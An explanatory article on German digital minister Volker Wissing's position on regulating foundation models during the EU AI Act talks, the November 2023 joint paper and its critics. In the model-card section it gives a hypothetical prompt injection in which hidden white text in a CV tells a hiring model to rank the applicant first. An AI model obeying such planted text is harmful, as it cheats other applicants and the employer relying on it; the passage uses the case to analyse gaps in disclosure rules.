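# Volker Wissing's stance on regulating foundation models during the EU AI Act negotiations

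## The dispute over foundation models and Wissing's place in it

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. In the autumn of 2023 negotiators were still arguing over foundation models, which are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. Volker Wissing was Germany's federal minister for digital affairs and transport from December 2021 to May 2025, and a member of the liberal Free Democratic Party (FDP) until November 2024. He wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI and to leave the models themselves to codes of conduct. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in a joint paper, which they circulated on 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. But Wissing's ministry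 did not lead on the Act inside the German government, so it is not obvious how far Germany's position was his.

### A law about uses

The Commission based a company's duties under the Act on the risk its AI system posed, which it judged by what the system was for. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by the state, and set mandatory requirements for systems in areas it listed as high-risk. These included scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan, assisting in surgery and sorting CVs for recruiters, according to the law firm Zeya's *The European Commission releases its draft regulation on Artificial Intelligence*. Most other software faced light duties or none. EU product safety law works in roughly the same way, with different rules for toys and cranes because people use them differently.

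A language model fits badly into such a scheme. Developers train it on a vast amount of text so that it can write, summarise and answer questions. One firm might use it to build a hiring tool that ranks job applicants, while another uses the same model to suggest recipes. Under the 2021 design, the hiring tool is high-risk and the recipe assistant is not, but the underlying model has no particular purpose and so belongs to no risk class. Kohn and van Neerven (2023) explain in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that few people outside the field knew of such models in April 2021, and that the Commission's proposal had no provisions for them.

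The gap mattered most to the maker of the hiring tool, which would have to show that its product met the high-risk requirements. The model's developer held much of the information the toolmaker needed, including how it trained the model, what tests it ran and where the model fails.

Parliament defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The final Act calls roughly the same thing a general-purpose AI model. A general-purpose AI system is a usable product that runs on such a model and can itself serve many purposes. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines an interface and other software with GPT-4, a model made by the American company OpenAI. The hiring tool is also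 a system, but it has only one purpose, and that purpose puts it on the high-risk list.

Three institutions had to agree on the text: the Commission, the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states. They negotiate in closed meetings called trilogues, where the Council's rotating presidency speaks for all the governments. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, told the digital committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that the presidency collects a mandate from the member states, negotiates on that basis and then checks back with them (Bundestag minutes, *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung*, 2023). Germany had no seat of its own in the trilogues, so its influence lay in what it would allow Spain to offer.

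### From the Council's text to the breakdown of 10 November

The Council tried to close the gap with rules for systems, and its position changed considerably in a little over a year, as Kohn and van Neerven show. Under Slovenia's presidency, in the second half of 2021, a new Article 52a left general-purpose AI outside the Act unless somebody sold or used it for a purpose that the Act covered. France's presidency added certain duties for general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI should meet all the requirements for high-risk systems.

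The Council's position, adopted unanimously on 6 December 2022, softened that last step. Its Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems but did not apply the high-risk rules to them directly. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), the Commission would first study the likely effects and then specify how the rules should apply in an implementing act, a piece of secondary law. Germany voted for the text and attached a statement that it could still be improved. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month before.

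Parliament wanted to regulate foundation models themselves. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. The new Article 28b imposed duties on all providers of foundation models, whatever the risk class of the eventual product. The law firm Sidley stressed in *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) that the article bound providers, not users. Users could still face other duties under the Act if the finished system was high-risk. Providers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, also had to disclose that content was AI-generated and document the copyrighted material in their training data.

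In the case of the hiring tool, Article 28b places duties on the developer of the language model before anyone has thought of using it to rank job applicants. The duties in Article 4b begin with a general-purpose system that may be used this way, and the Commission decides later what they require. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a Spanish presidency note of 28 November 2023, treats the two articles as responses to the same concern that apply at different points in the supply chain.

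At a trilogue on 24 October 2023, a compromise seemed close. It was a two-tier approach in which all providers of foundation models would have basic duties, and only providers of the most powerful models would have strict ones. Parliament gave up its demand for uniform rules for all models. Spain circulated a draft on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, it would have required all providers to supply technical documentation on their models' capabilities and limits, and to prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to enter them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. If a provider licensed a general-purpose system to firms that used it for risky purposes, it would have had to name the possible high-risk uses and give those firms, such as the maker of the hiring tool, the information they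 needed.

Two days later the presidency added a plan for enforcement. The Commission alone would investigate and punish breaches of certain duties, and it could demand access to a model to do so, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). For models the draft called "high-impact", the plan included adversarial evaluations, in which testers try to make a model fail. Nobody had settled which models counted as high-impact. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, but Parliament thought the choice too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act.

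On 9 November, in a Council working group on telecommunications, governments went beyond the argument over criteria and objected to any rules for foundation models. Negotiators met for a technical trilogue on the models the next day, and Parliament's representatives walked out together because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate, as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. (Kohn and van Neerven treat the two meetings as one and date the walkout to 9 November.) The talks stopped so abruptly because, under the procedure Brantner described, a presidency without the backing of the largest member states has nothing to offer in negotiations. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss and was among those who left, said afterwards that he had put the Act's chances that day at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he had returned to even odds, according to IAPP's *After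 unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

Accounts differ on which countries were behind the objection, but the three cited here all include Germany. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, names France and Germany. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* attributes it to several member states, including those two, and Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) also names Italy.

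### Who spoke for Germany

Germany's government was a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and FDP. The economy ministry, under the Green vice-chancellor Robert Habeck, and the FDP-held justice ministry jointly led on the AI Act, while Wissing's ministry handled the talks on AI in the G7 and G20. Benjamin Brake, the head of its department for digital and data policy, described this division of work to the digital committee on 15 November 2023. He added that the government had a united position on AI regulation.

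The minutes of that meeting, the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), show the arrangement in practice. Reinhard Brandl, an MP from the conservative opposition (CDU/CSU), asked where the trilogue was stuck on foundation models. Anna Christmann, the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, answered him, although Wissing's own state secretary, Daniela Kluckert, was in the room and had just reported on the AI Safety Summit Britain had hosted at the start of the month.

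Brandl raised the point again on 13 December, five days after negotiators had reached a provisional deal. The committee first questioned Brantner and Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a senior justice official, about the result. When Wissing arrived afterwards, Brandl told him that the digital ministry and its minister had played no part in that hearing. He added that he liked and agreed with the position Wissing had taken in the press, but had no impression that it had entered the negotiations in any form, because the officials from the other two ministries had not mentioned it.

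Wissing called this a particularly unsuitable example. He said that he and his ministry had played an important part in the Act. He had represented Germany in the G7 and G20 and had personally proposed that the G7's digital ministers draw up a code of conduct for AI developers, partly to prepare the ground for the AI Act. The government had also agreed on its position early and had spoken clearly at the meeting of EU telecommunications ministers the week before.

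Most of that answer concerns the G7, which did not write the Act. The ministers' meeting is better evidence, but it shows only that Wissing's side presented an agreed position, not that it shaped it. Meyer-Cabri had given him stronger support earlier that afternoon. Asked about Wissing's warning that the Act had to be done properly, he said that the minister had formulated this aim for the whole government. He also said that the government as a whole had agreed the joint paper with France and Italy, and that no single ministry had written it. The Bundestag minutes therefore show Wissing publicly advocating a position that other ministries took to the Council, but they do not show who thought of it first. Wissing's own party, the FDP, held one of the two lead ministries, so this was not simply a case of the Greens shutting him out.

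### Germany's line before the joint paper

The government's written answers to MPs, which the economy ministry sent on behalf of the whole government, show how its position developed over the autumn. On 25 August 2023, the government told MPs of the Left party that it did not currently regard foundation models as high-risk systems, because they lacked the concrete purpose that could put them on the high-risk list (Bundesregierung, 2023). It argued that the Council's text already dealt with the risks through its rules for general-purpose systems, and that the choice between that approach and Parliament's was a main subject of the trilogue. It wanted any requirements for generative AI to be proportionate and workable along the supply chain, and it did not want them to deter European developers. Its own review was still under way.

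Two months later, the government was more willing to state a preference. Its second answer, *Vorschlag des Europäischen Parlaments zum Verordnungsvorschlag der Europäischen Kommission*, went to MPs of the far-right AfD and is dated 25 October, the day after the trilogue that seemed to settle on two tiers. The government wrote that regulation should start "primarily" with the application, because inherent risks such as errors, hate speech, disinformation, manipulation and discrimination first become real there. It welcomed transparency about training data in principle, as long as developers could reasonably provide it and keep legitimate secrets. It rejected adding a duty to open interfaces for independent researchers. Three of the questions asked for a judgement on Article 28b, and each time the government referred to its general statement, either directly or through another answer.

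Christmann gave the fullest account of the government's stance, which she called very clear, on 15 November, five days after the walkout. She said the Act should separate the development of models from their application, with application in the core of the Act. For development, Germany wanted rules on transparency and some basic general information, which she thought was close to what Parliament had proposed. Joana Cotar, an MP without a party group, then raised the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's accusation that Germany and France were torpedoing the talks to protect national champions such as the German developer Aleph Alpha. Christmann replied that Germany wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for developers of AI models in Europe.

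Kohn and van Neerven describe the events of November as a sudden U-turn, which seems too strong for Germany. It had voted in 2022 for a text that put duties on systems, and it had told the Bundestag in October that regulation should begin with the application. In November it became willing to hold up the talks over this point. Even then, Christmann accepted transparency rules for the companies that develop models. She did not say what should happen to a developer who broke those rules. Three days later, the joint paper took a position on that question that Parliament would not accept.

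## "Regulate the application, not the technology": the argument and its critics

Wissing was very pleased with the joint paper, according to a Reuters report carried in Euronews' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation*. He told the agency that Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted "to play in the top AI league worldwide". He gave his reasons more fully to the Bundestag's digital committee on 13 December 2023, where he also softened the demand, saying that the Act should leave the technology alone as far as possible.

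His remarks add up to an argument with four premises:

1. Risk arises when somebody uses AI, and not in the model.
2. AI changes so fast that nobody can foresee the effects of regulating the technology itself.
3. Strict rules would drive development out of Europe.
4. Governments can manage the safety risks only globally, so the G7's code of conduct is the right instrument for developers.

Wissing stated the last three in the committee. He mostly took the first for granted, but the joint paper spelled it out.

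Wissing supported having an AI Act. In April 2023 he told *Bild am Sonntag* that Europe quickly needed a legal framework for the use of AI and that this must not take years again. His party, the FDP, republished the interview as *KI-Systeme dürfen uns nicht manipulieren, sie müssen uns unterstützen* (2023). In December, according to the Bundestag minutes, he told the committee that a European solution was right and that AI had to be regulated, but cleverly. Barbara Benkstein, an AfD member of the committee, recalled that he had also warned that the Act had to be done properly and had played down its possible failure.

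### Does the risk lie in the use?

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that the joint paper placed the inherent risks in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, used the same idea to argue against tiered rules for models. In its *Beim AI Act nicht vom risikobasierten Ansatz abweichen* (2023), its president Ralf Wintergerst called such rules a wrong turn because they were based on a model's size, which does not measure its risk.

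The premise is true in the sense that a model cannot cause harm, for example when ranking job applicants, until someone uses it. But legislators also have to consider who can prevent the harm, which varies from case to case.

If a hiring tool ranks women below equally qualified men, its maker has to answer for this under rules on uses, as long as recruitment stays on the high-risk list. According to the Bundestag minutes, Anke Domscheit-Berg, then a Left party MP, complained in November that the conservative opposition wanted to take job-advertising systems off the list, although people had already found risks of discrimination in them. If the bias comes from the training of the underlying model, every other product built on that model may share it, and each maker has to discover it separately. Jascha Bareis argued on Verfassungsblog that without a thorough assessment of the model, its security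 gaps and biases spread into the applications.

Somebody might ask a general-purpose chatbot for help writing malicious software. Nobody sold the chatbot for that purpose, and the high-risk list does not cover crimes that a user might commit with an ordinary product. The Council's Article 4b would not have covered this case either, because it depended on a listed use. Criminal law can punish the user afterwards, but before release the developer is best placed to test whether the model gives such help and to train it to refuse.

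Governments were already discussing this kind of case. The chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) show that the summit's first roundtable, held at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, covered risks to global safety from the misuse of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models.

Bitkom replied that a model's provider cannot foresee or fully prevent the effects of applications that others build on it. That is a fair point about the hiring tool, whose maker decides what the ranking is for and who relies on it. It is much weaker for the malware case, where the danger comes from a capability of the model itself, which the developer can test for directly. So the first premise holds for the risks the Commission had in mind in 2021, but not for all the risks that governments were discussing by late 2023.

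### Rules for a technology that keeps changing

Wissing told the committee that he was very worried about regulating the technology, because nobody could really judge how far such a regulation would reach. He said AI could develop so quickly that Europe would soon have rules that did not fit. Bitkom cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as a precedent, which it said still left firms legally uncertain after five years.

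Rapid technological change is a problem for rules on uses as well. The Commission's proposal regulated uses, and ChatGPT made it outdated within nineteen months. If rapid change is a reason to keep models out of the law, it is also a reason to distrust any fixed list of high-risk uses.

The usual reply is that legislators can write a law so that others can update it. In late November, according to Agence Europe, MEPs suggested sorting models by criteria that could change as the technology and the industry developed, and perhaps exempting models used in fundamental research. In December, Wissing's party colleague Maximilian Funke-Kaiser asked Franziska Brantner of the economy ministry whether the Act could keep up. She defended a similar approach, saying that the line between ordinary and riskier models could be moved without another trilogue.

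In a position paper of 15 November, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK, 2023) wanted the criteria for models to keep pace with the technology. It also wanted the Act itself to settle the important questions instead of leaving them to later secondary legislation. Flexibility conflicts with this second aim, because a firm planning a product today gains little from a law whose key threshold may change next year.

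Wissing wanted standards bodies to regulate AI models instead, according to the headline of Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023), dated 26 November. Such bodies can revise a standard without going back to a parliament, but they are not necessarily quick. Brantner pointed out that they work by consensus among companies, consumers and other groups from many countries, which she called not entirely trivial. The second premise is therefore a decent argument for keeping technical detail out of the statute, but a much weaker one for imposing no statutory duties on model developers at all.

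### Would developers leave?

Wissing warned the committee that development might move elsewhere if the rules did not fit. He had put this more bluntly in April, when his interviewers raised Italy's action against ChatGPT. If every European state followed Italy, he said, nobody would develop AI applications in Europe, and people would be left with Chinese and American systems. On Bitkom's podcast, summarized in the association's *Digitalminister Wissing* (2023), he compared the strategic danger of relying on foreign AI with the medicine shortages of the pandemic and said that Europe had to master the technology, not only import it. He added that he wanted neither a race to regulate nor a race to deregulate.

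Much of industry shared Wissing's concern about regulating foundation models. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 150 executives, including the heads of Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter in June 2023 that Parliament's rules could push innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw from European foundation models. On 17 November, the day before the joint paper, the German and French industry federations BDI and MEDEF wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier regulation, according to Table.Media's *Industrie fordert neuen Ansatz für Foundation Models* (2023). Bitkom endorsed the joint paper six days later and predicted that rules for models would drive companies and experts out of Europe.

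Supporters of this view could point to Europe's lag in AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), a joint statement by digital industry associations, reported that only 8% of European companies used AI and that barely 3% of the world's AI start-ups worth more than a billion dollars came from the EU. Reinhard Brandl, the conservative MP, told the committee in November that 73% of large models came from the United States and 15% from China.

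These figures show that Europe was behind, but they cannot show that rules for models would make matters worse, because no such rules yet applied. There are also reasons to doubt that developers would leave. The Act was to cover anyone who sold AI in the EU, wherever they were based, so a developer that moved to California would escape it only by giving up its European customers. The United States also had some rules of its own. On 30 October President Biden had signed an executive order that, as Bareis noted, required developers of certain foundation models to report their safety tests to the federal government.

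The remaining argument is that compliance costs burden a small developer far more than Google. The DIHK warned that heavy regulation could favour larger firms. But that is a reason to go easy on small developers, which the two-tier approach did. When Funke-Kaiser asked in December which models exceeded the threshold for the stricter tier, Brantner named GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. For the basic tier, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023) proposed disclosure duties that it expected to add very little cost.

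### Aleph Alpha and Mistral

Some critics thought the competitiveness argument served two companies in particular, Aleph Alpha and the French developer Mistral. Bengio's accusation about national champions had reached the Bundestag in November. Bareis named both companies and wrote that the three governments had acted under pressure from such firms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) gave a similar explanation.

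The lobbying itself is well documented. Besides the letters from executives and industry federations, Bitkom and its French counterpart, Numeum, wrote a joint paper in October, *Artificial Intelligence Act in the Trilogue Negotiations* (2023). Mistral's cofounder Cédric O, an ally of President Macron who had been France's minister for the digital economy until 2022, led the company's efforts, according to Meyer (2023), in *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*. Wissing appeared on the podcast of Bitkom's president eight days after Bitkom endorsed the joint paper. Creative industries, by contrast, wanted rules for models, largely to find out what material developers had trained them on.

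The claim about motive is an inference, and Meyer presented it as one. He thought the governments' reasons were "likely" domestic, and noted that Berlin enthusiastically championed Aleph Alpha, which had money from SAP and Bosch. Bareis stated the pressure as a fact but described no particular meeting or letter. The evidence about O concerns Paris and has little bearing on Wissing.

The timing also counts somewhat against the simplest version of the charge. Wissing was already calling for a law on the *use* of AI in April, two months before Parliament adopted its duties for foundation models. That does not rule out earlier contacts, and the government as a whole hardened its line only in the autumn. Wissing also openly supported European developers, telling the committee that AI should thrive in Germany among developers as well as users. It remains unproven that he or his colleagues acted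 for Aleph Alpha in particular.

### The G7 code as the global instrument

Wissing told the committee he preferred the G7 code because it would create the same conditions for companies everywhere, and because governments could control the safety risks of AI well only at the global level, not at the European level and certainly not at the national one.

The G7 leaders issued the code on 30 October 2023 as part of the Hiroshima AI process. Under the code, developers of advanced AI should identify and reduce risks early, be open about what their systems can and cannot do, and label AI-generated content, according to *G7 nations publish code of conduct for artificial intelligence*, a text by Wissing's ministry in Internationales Verkehrswesen. Companies follow the code voluntarily.

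Wissing's claim to have personally proposed such a code fits his known movements. The Bundesregierung's *G-7-Digitalministertreffen in Japan* confirms that he represented Germany when the G7's digital ministers met in Japan on 30 April. Table.Media (2023) reported that the final agreement came during his trip to Washington and New York in October. His state secretary, Daniela Kluckert, told the committee that Germany had initiated the Hiroshima process. Maximilian Mordhorst, another FDP member, said more modestly that Wissing had helped to push the code forward. All three belonged to the same party, so their accounts make it likely that he played an active role but do not prove that the idea was his.

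Two days after the code came out, 28 states met at Bletchley to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Wissing's ministry wanted more attention to what AI could do for people, and Benjamin Brake, who stood in for the minister on the second day, said it had worked hard for this beforehand. The digital ministers did hold a session on opportunities, in which the Germans stressed health care, but Brake conceded that the summit had been mainly about risks. Anna Christmann said that Habeck had been as firm as Wissing's ministry, pressing for the leaders' summary to mention opportunities at the start.

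The fourth premise is weak where it moves from "global" to "voluntary", because a voluntary code creates equal conditions only among the companies that follow it. China, the second-largest source of models by Brandl's count, is not in the G7. The DIHK welcomed the code but insisted it must not replace transparency requirements for foundation models, because equal conditions needed binding rules. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) likewise described the code as a complement to the binding rules of the AI Act. Wissing himself said he had meant the code partly as preparation for the Act.

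A better version of his argument is that if the EU goes well beyond what other countries ask, companies face several standards instead of one, and the common approach starts to weaken. That would justify keeping European duties close to the G7's list, but the EU could still make the items on that list compulsory.

### The firms that build on someone else's model

The most damaging objection to Wissing's position came from within the economy he wanted to help. He told the committee he worried that Germany's small and medium-sized companies might be too slow to adopt AI. Many of them would adopt it by building on someone else's model.

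If the maker of the hiring tool has twenty employees, the high-risk rules require this small firm to manage the product's risks, document how it works and show that it is accurate and robust. The firm can feed in invented CVs and compare the rankings, but otherwise it depends on what the model's developer chooses to reveal. It could ask for the missing information in its contract, but the developer has thousands of customers and little reason to negotiate with this one. Stanford CRFM called it "myopic" to place all the burdens downstream, since model providers often have "asymmetric bargaining power to shape contracts".

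The firm can then sell the tool and accept a legal risk it cannot measure, pay for tests that the developer could have run once for everybody, or drop the product. Bareis described the overall effect as a transfer of compliance and liability costs from the biggest AI companies to thousands of small firms, public agencies and other users. If he is right, leaving models out of the Act moves the cost of regulation to the companies least able to bear it, and may slow the adoption that Wissing wanted.

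Brantner accepted the central point in December. She said that smaller German companies in high-risk areas would be liable for their products and needed access to the relevant information to develop them at all. The joint paper partly addressed this by asking developers to publish model cards, so Bareis went too far in saying that *all* the costs would move downstream. But a card helps a downstream company only if it is complete and correct, and at first nobody could have penalised a developer for an incomplete or incorrect card.

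The DIHK took a middle position. It speaks for 79 regional chambers whose several million members range from kiosk owners to the largest listed companies, so it represents far more users of AI than developers of foundation models. It thought Parliament's Article 28b went too far because no developer could fully foresee a model's risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also considered the two-tier approach immature. It objected to using computing power to separate the tiers and feared that developers would deliberately build weaker models to stay below the threshold.

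Yet the DIHK, Germany's broadest business organisation, also wanted developers to remain responsible. Three days before the joint paper, it was calling for legally binding transparency rules that would make them document their models and disclose enough for downstream firms to meet their own duties under the Act. This answers Bitkom's complaint about foresight, because a developer can report how it trained and tested a model without predicting what every customer will do with it. It also shows that German business groups disagreed about how to regulate foundation models.

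## Mandatory self-regulation: what the joint paper proposed and how it was received

The joint paper by the governments of Italy, France and Germany, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, is a non-paper, an informal position document that governments circulate during negotiations. It is short, and only about half of it concerns foundation models. The three governments welcomed the AI Act and accepted comprehensive rules for AI systems, then set out a separate scheme for the foundation models on which such systems are built.

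### From Rome to Brussels

According to the Bundestag minutes, Franziska Brantner told the digital committee in December that the French, German and Italian economy ministers had initiated the common position at a meeting in Rome. The German government then agreed the text across its ministries, and France and Germany passed it to the Spanish presidency. When Reinhard Brandl asked who exactly had written it, Brantner replied that France, Germany and Italy had.

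TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* dates the Rome meeting to late October. A press release about the meeting promised "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The non-paper contains the same words, including the capital C in "Companies", which supports Brantner's account.

Germany's economy minister was Robert Habeck, a Green, so the paper did not start in Wissing's ministry. Habeck also had doubts about strict rules. At an October panel with Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, he warned that very large companies might cope with the Act while smaller ones such as Aleph Alpha struggled. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, said after a Franco-German cabinet meeting the same month that the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. Wissing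 defended the paper in public, but Habeck and Scholz had taken similar positions before it appeared.

### How the scheme would have worked

The governments opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes were meant to keep information flowing along the supply chain and to protect models against abuse. They could follow the G7 principles and the approach of Article 69 of the draft Act, both of which were voluntary. Under that article in the Commission's 2021 proposal, the Commission and the member states were to encourage codes under which makers of lower-risk systems would voluntarily meet the requirements for high-risk systems. Companies or their associations could write these codes.

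The compulsory part of the scheme was a model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. The card had to contain the information a reader needs to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments pointed to current practice among developers and gave examples of what to include, but did not set a full list. The examples were the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the intended use and possible limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

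An AI governance body "could" help develop guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public.

The governments proposed no sanctions at first. They would consider them only after an observation period, and only if companies had repeatedly reported breaches of the transparency requirements that developers then failed to correct. After an analysis of these failures and how best to deal with them, a sanction system "could" follow, but the governments did not commit to one.

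They also rejected a two-tier approach in a single sentence, without giving a reason. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, which draws on Reuters, explains that if a code bound only the big, mostly American providers, customers might trust smaller European ones less and take their business elsewhere. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the warning that rules would drive developers out of Europe, because it implies that customers value a provider more when it has to follow rules.

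### Voluntary, binding or mandatory?

Journalists described the scheme in conflicting terms. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* referred to both "mandatory self regulation" and voluntary codes of conduct. The Decoder reported that the rules would be voluntary but would bind companies that signed up to them.

A rule is voluntary if a company can ignore it without breaking any obligation, as with the G7 code. It is binding if the company is legally required to follow it, and an authority or a court can normally enforce it. The Decoder's version falls between the two, since a company could stay out but would have to comply once it joined. The non-paper's model card was mandatory in the sense that every developer would have to publish one, with no sign-up step.

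But the governments did not specify whether the Act itself or only the codes would require model cards. If the Act required them, a developer without one would be breaking EU law, even if no fine followed. If only the codes did, a developer that had adopted no code would not have to produce one. Agence Europe understood the paper to mean that only the codes would require them, reporting that the three countries did not want rules for foundation models in the Act's text.

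Jascha Bareis asked on Verfassungsblog how a rule could be mandatory without any enforcement or sanction. Formally it can be, because legislators sometimes impose duties without attaching a penalty, but developers might not treat such a duty as mandatory.

### A model card with the security results left out

Suppose a developer red-teams a new language model and finds that hidden text in a document can override the model's instructions. A job applicant could add a line of white text to her CV telling the model to rank her first. The developer publishes a model card that covers the model's size, intended uses and bias studies, but leaves out the security results. A small firm then builds its hiring tool on the model.

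A developer that left red-teaming results out of its model card might not breach the code. The governments wanted the cards to address "some level of transparency and security" and mentioned red-teaming only as an example of existing practice. The code would determine whether the cards had to include the results, and under the Article 69 approach developers could write the code.

Even if the code required test results, the governance body could check the model card but would not have to. If it did, it would notice missing results but could not tell whether the developer ran no tests or left out results it disliked, because the governments gave it no power to demand test records or examine the model. Spain's enforcement plan of 7 November, by contrast, would have given the Commission access to models. False results would be even harder to catch. *Protect the EU AI Act*, a critique by the non-profit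 Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, argues that model cards in general rest on the developer's own assessment, which no third party confirms.

Another company could report the omission. The toolmaker would want the missing results, but its product depends on this developer, so it may not want a quarrel. A competing developer has more reason to complain, unless its own model cards leave out just as much. The non-paper provides no reporting channel for researchers or job applicants.

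If somebody complained, the authority would publish the suspected violation. This is the strongest part of the scheme, because a developer with competitors may release the results rather than lose customers. It would have less effect on a developer whose customers have no alternative. It could also be unfair to a developer that had done nothing wrong, since the governments did not provide for a hearing before publication.

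If the developer ignored the publicity, nobody could fine it. The observation period would continue for a length of time the governments left open, and one omission would not count as a repeated breach. A developer could add the results whenever somebody complained and leave them out again for its next model. Even if enough uncorrected breaches accumulated, the EU would still have to create the penalties, probably through new legislation, and it had already spent two and a half years on the AI Act. The new penalties would not normally apply to the original model card. Meanwhile, the toolmaker would be responsible for the security of a high-risk product.

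A developer could also disclose the weakness, never fix it, and still meet the only mandatory requirement. The sanctions the governments had in mind would not apply, because they covered only transparency.

### Parliament's answer

Some MEPs had objected to this approach before the paper existed. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch MEP from the GroenLinks party, told TIME on 14 November that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models" and perhaps transparency for the bigger ones, which she called "an absolute no go".

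Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, sounded more flexible a day later. According to Agence Europe, he thought taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI council and implementing acts might break the deadlock, but he added that delegating the issue was not the outcome he wanted. He made the remark three days before the joint paper, though it is sometimes cited as a reaction to it. His fallback still went further than the paper because implementing acts, unlike codes of conduct, are binding law.

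The paper itself caused more anger. An unnamed Parliament official called it "a declaration of war" in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote in the following days that Parliament could not accept it. His reason, quoted by Meyer, was that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was "exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". If Voss was right, the two sides largely agreed on what developers should do but disagreed about whether the law should require it. His post put him at odds with Brandl, a fellow conservative who sat in the Bundestag and liked Wissing's position.

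Table.Media reported on 21 November that no qualified majority for statutory rules was in sight in the Council. Such a majority must represent 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy together have almost half of that population, but they needed a fourth government to block a text. The Spanish presidency said only that it appreciated the contribution and would keep working towards an agreement.

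### Researchers, campaigners and data protection authorities

In a letter on 28 November, AI experts warned the German government that if the Act no longer covered foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure" (quoted in Verfassungsblog). Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, wrote a separate letter, dated 26 November, to Macron, Scholz and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. According to *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* (Davies, 2023), Atomium argued that companies left to regulate themselves might put profits ahead of public safety.

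Daniel Privitera, who headed the Center for AI Risks and Impacts (KIRA), told Table.Media on 24 November that lawmakers should impose strict rules only on the strongest models. He also thought Europe would harm itself by letting American developers write their own rules. His plan would have spared most European developers, which addressed Wissing's worry about competitiveness, but the three governments had ruled out any tiered approach.

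Agnès Callamard, the secretary general of Amnesty International, told the three countries not to give in to the technology industry. In ANSA's *France, Germany, Italy must not undermine AI Act* (2023), she calls "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that companies have promoted to avoid binding rules. The harms she listed came from the use of AI in mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control. The Act could regulate these uses whatever happened to foundation models, so her examples supported a strong AI Act more than rules for models in particular. Her point about delay was stronger, since a long fight over models could also hold up protections against those uses.

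Germany's federal and state data protection authorities also opposed taking foundation models out of the Act and relying on self-regulation. In a joint statement, which Table.Media reported on 30 November, they said the legal uncertainty would unsettle both citizens and companies. The three governments had called legal certainty "of utmost importance". The authorities had the stronger argument, at least for the firm with the hiring tool, which could not have known from the non-paper what a model card had to contain or who would check it.

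The Future of Life Institute overstated its case when it accused the three countries of wanting to exempt foundation models "from regulation entirely", since the joint paper included a compulsory model card. But the institute had a useful precedent for doubting self-regulation, because X, formerly Twitter, had left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and the Commission could not stop it.

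### The government's replies

A spokesperson for Germany's permanent representation in Brussels told TIME that regulating the models "too much too early" would hinder innovation, especially at the companies developing them. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry also defended the position on 13 December, when Barbara Benkstein asked why the government had become sceptical of regulation so late. He said the government had always supported an AI Act, and had wanted mandatory self-regulation only for models because that field was changing particularly fast. When Benkstein also asked whether the bad feeling over the initiative had passed, Evelyn Graß of the economy ministry replied that she did not know what bad feeling Benkstein meant.

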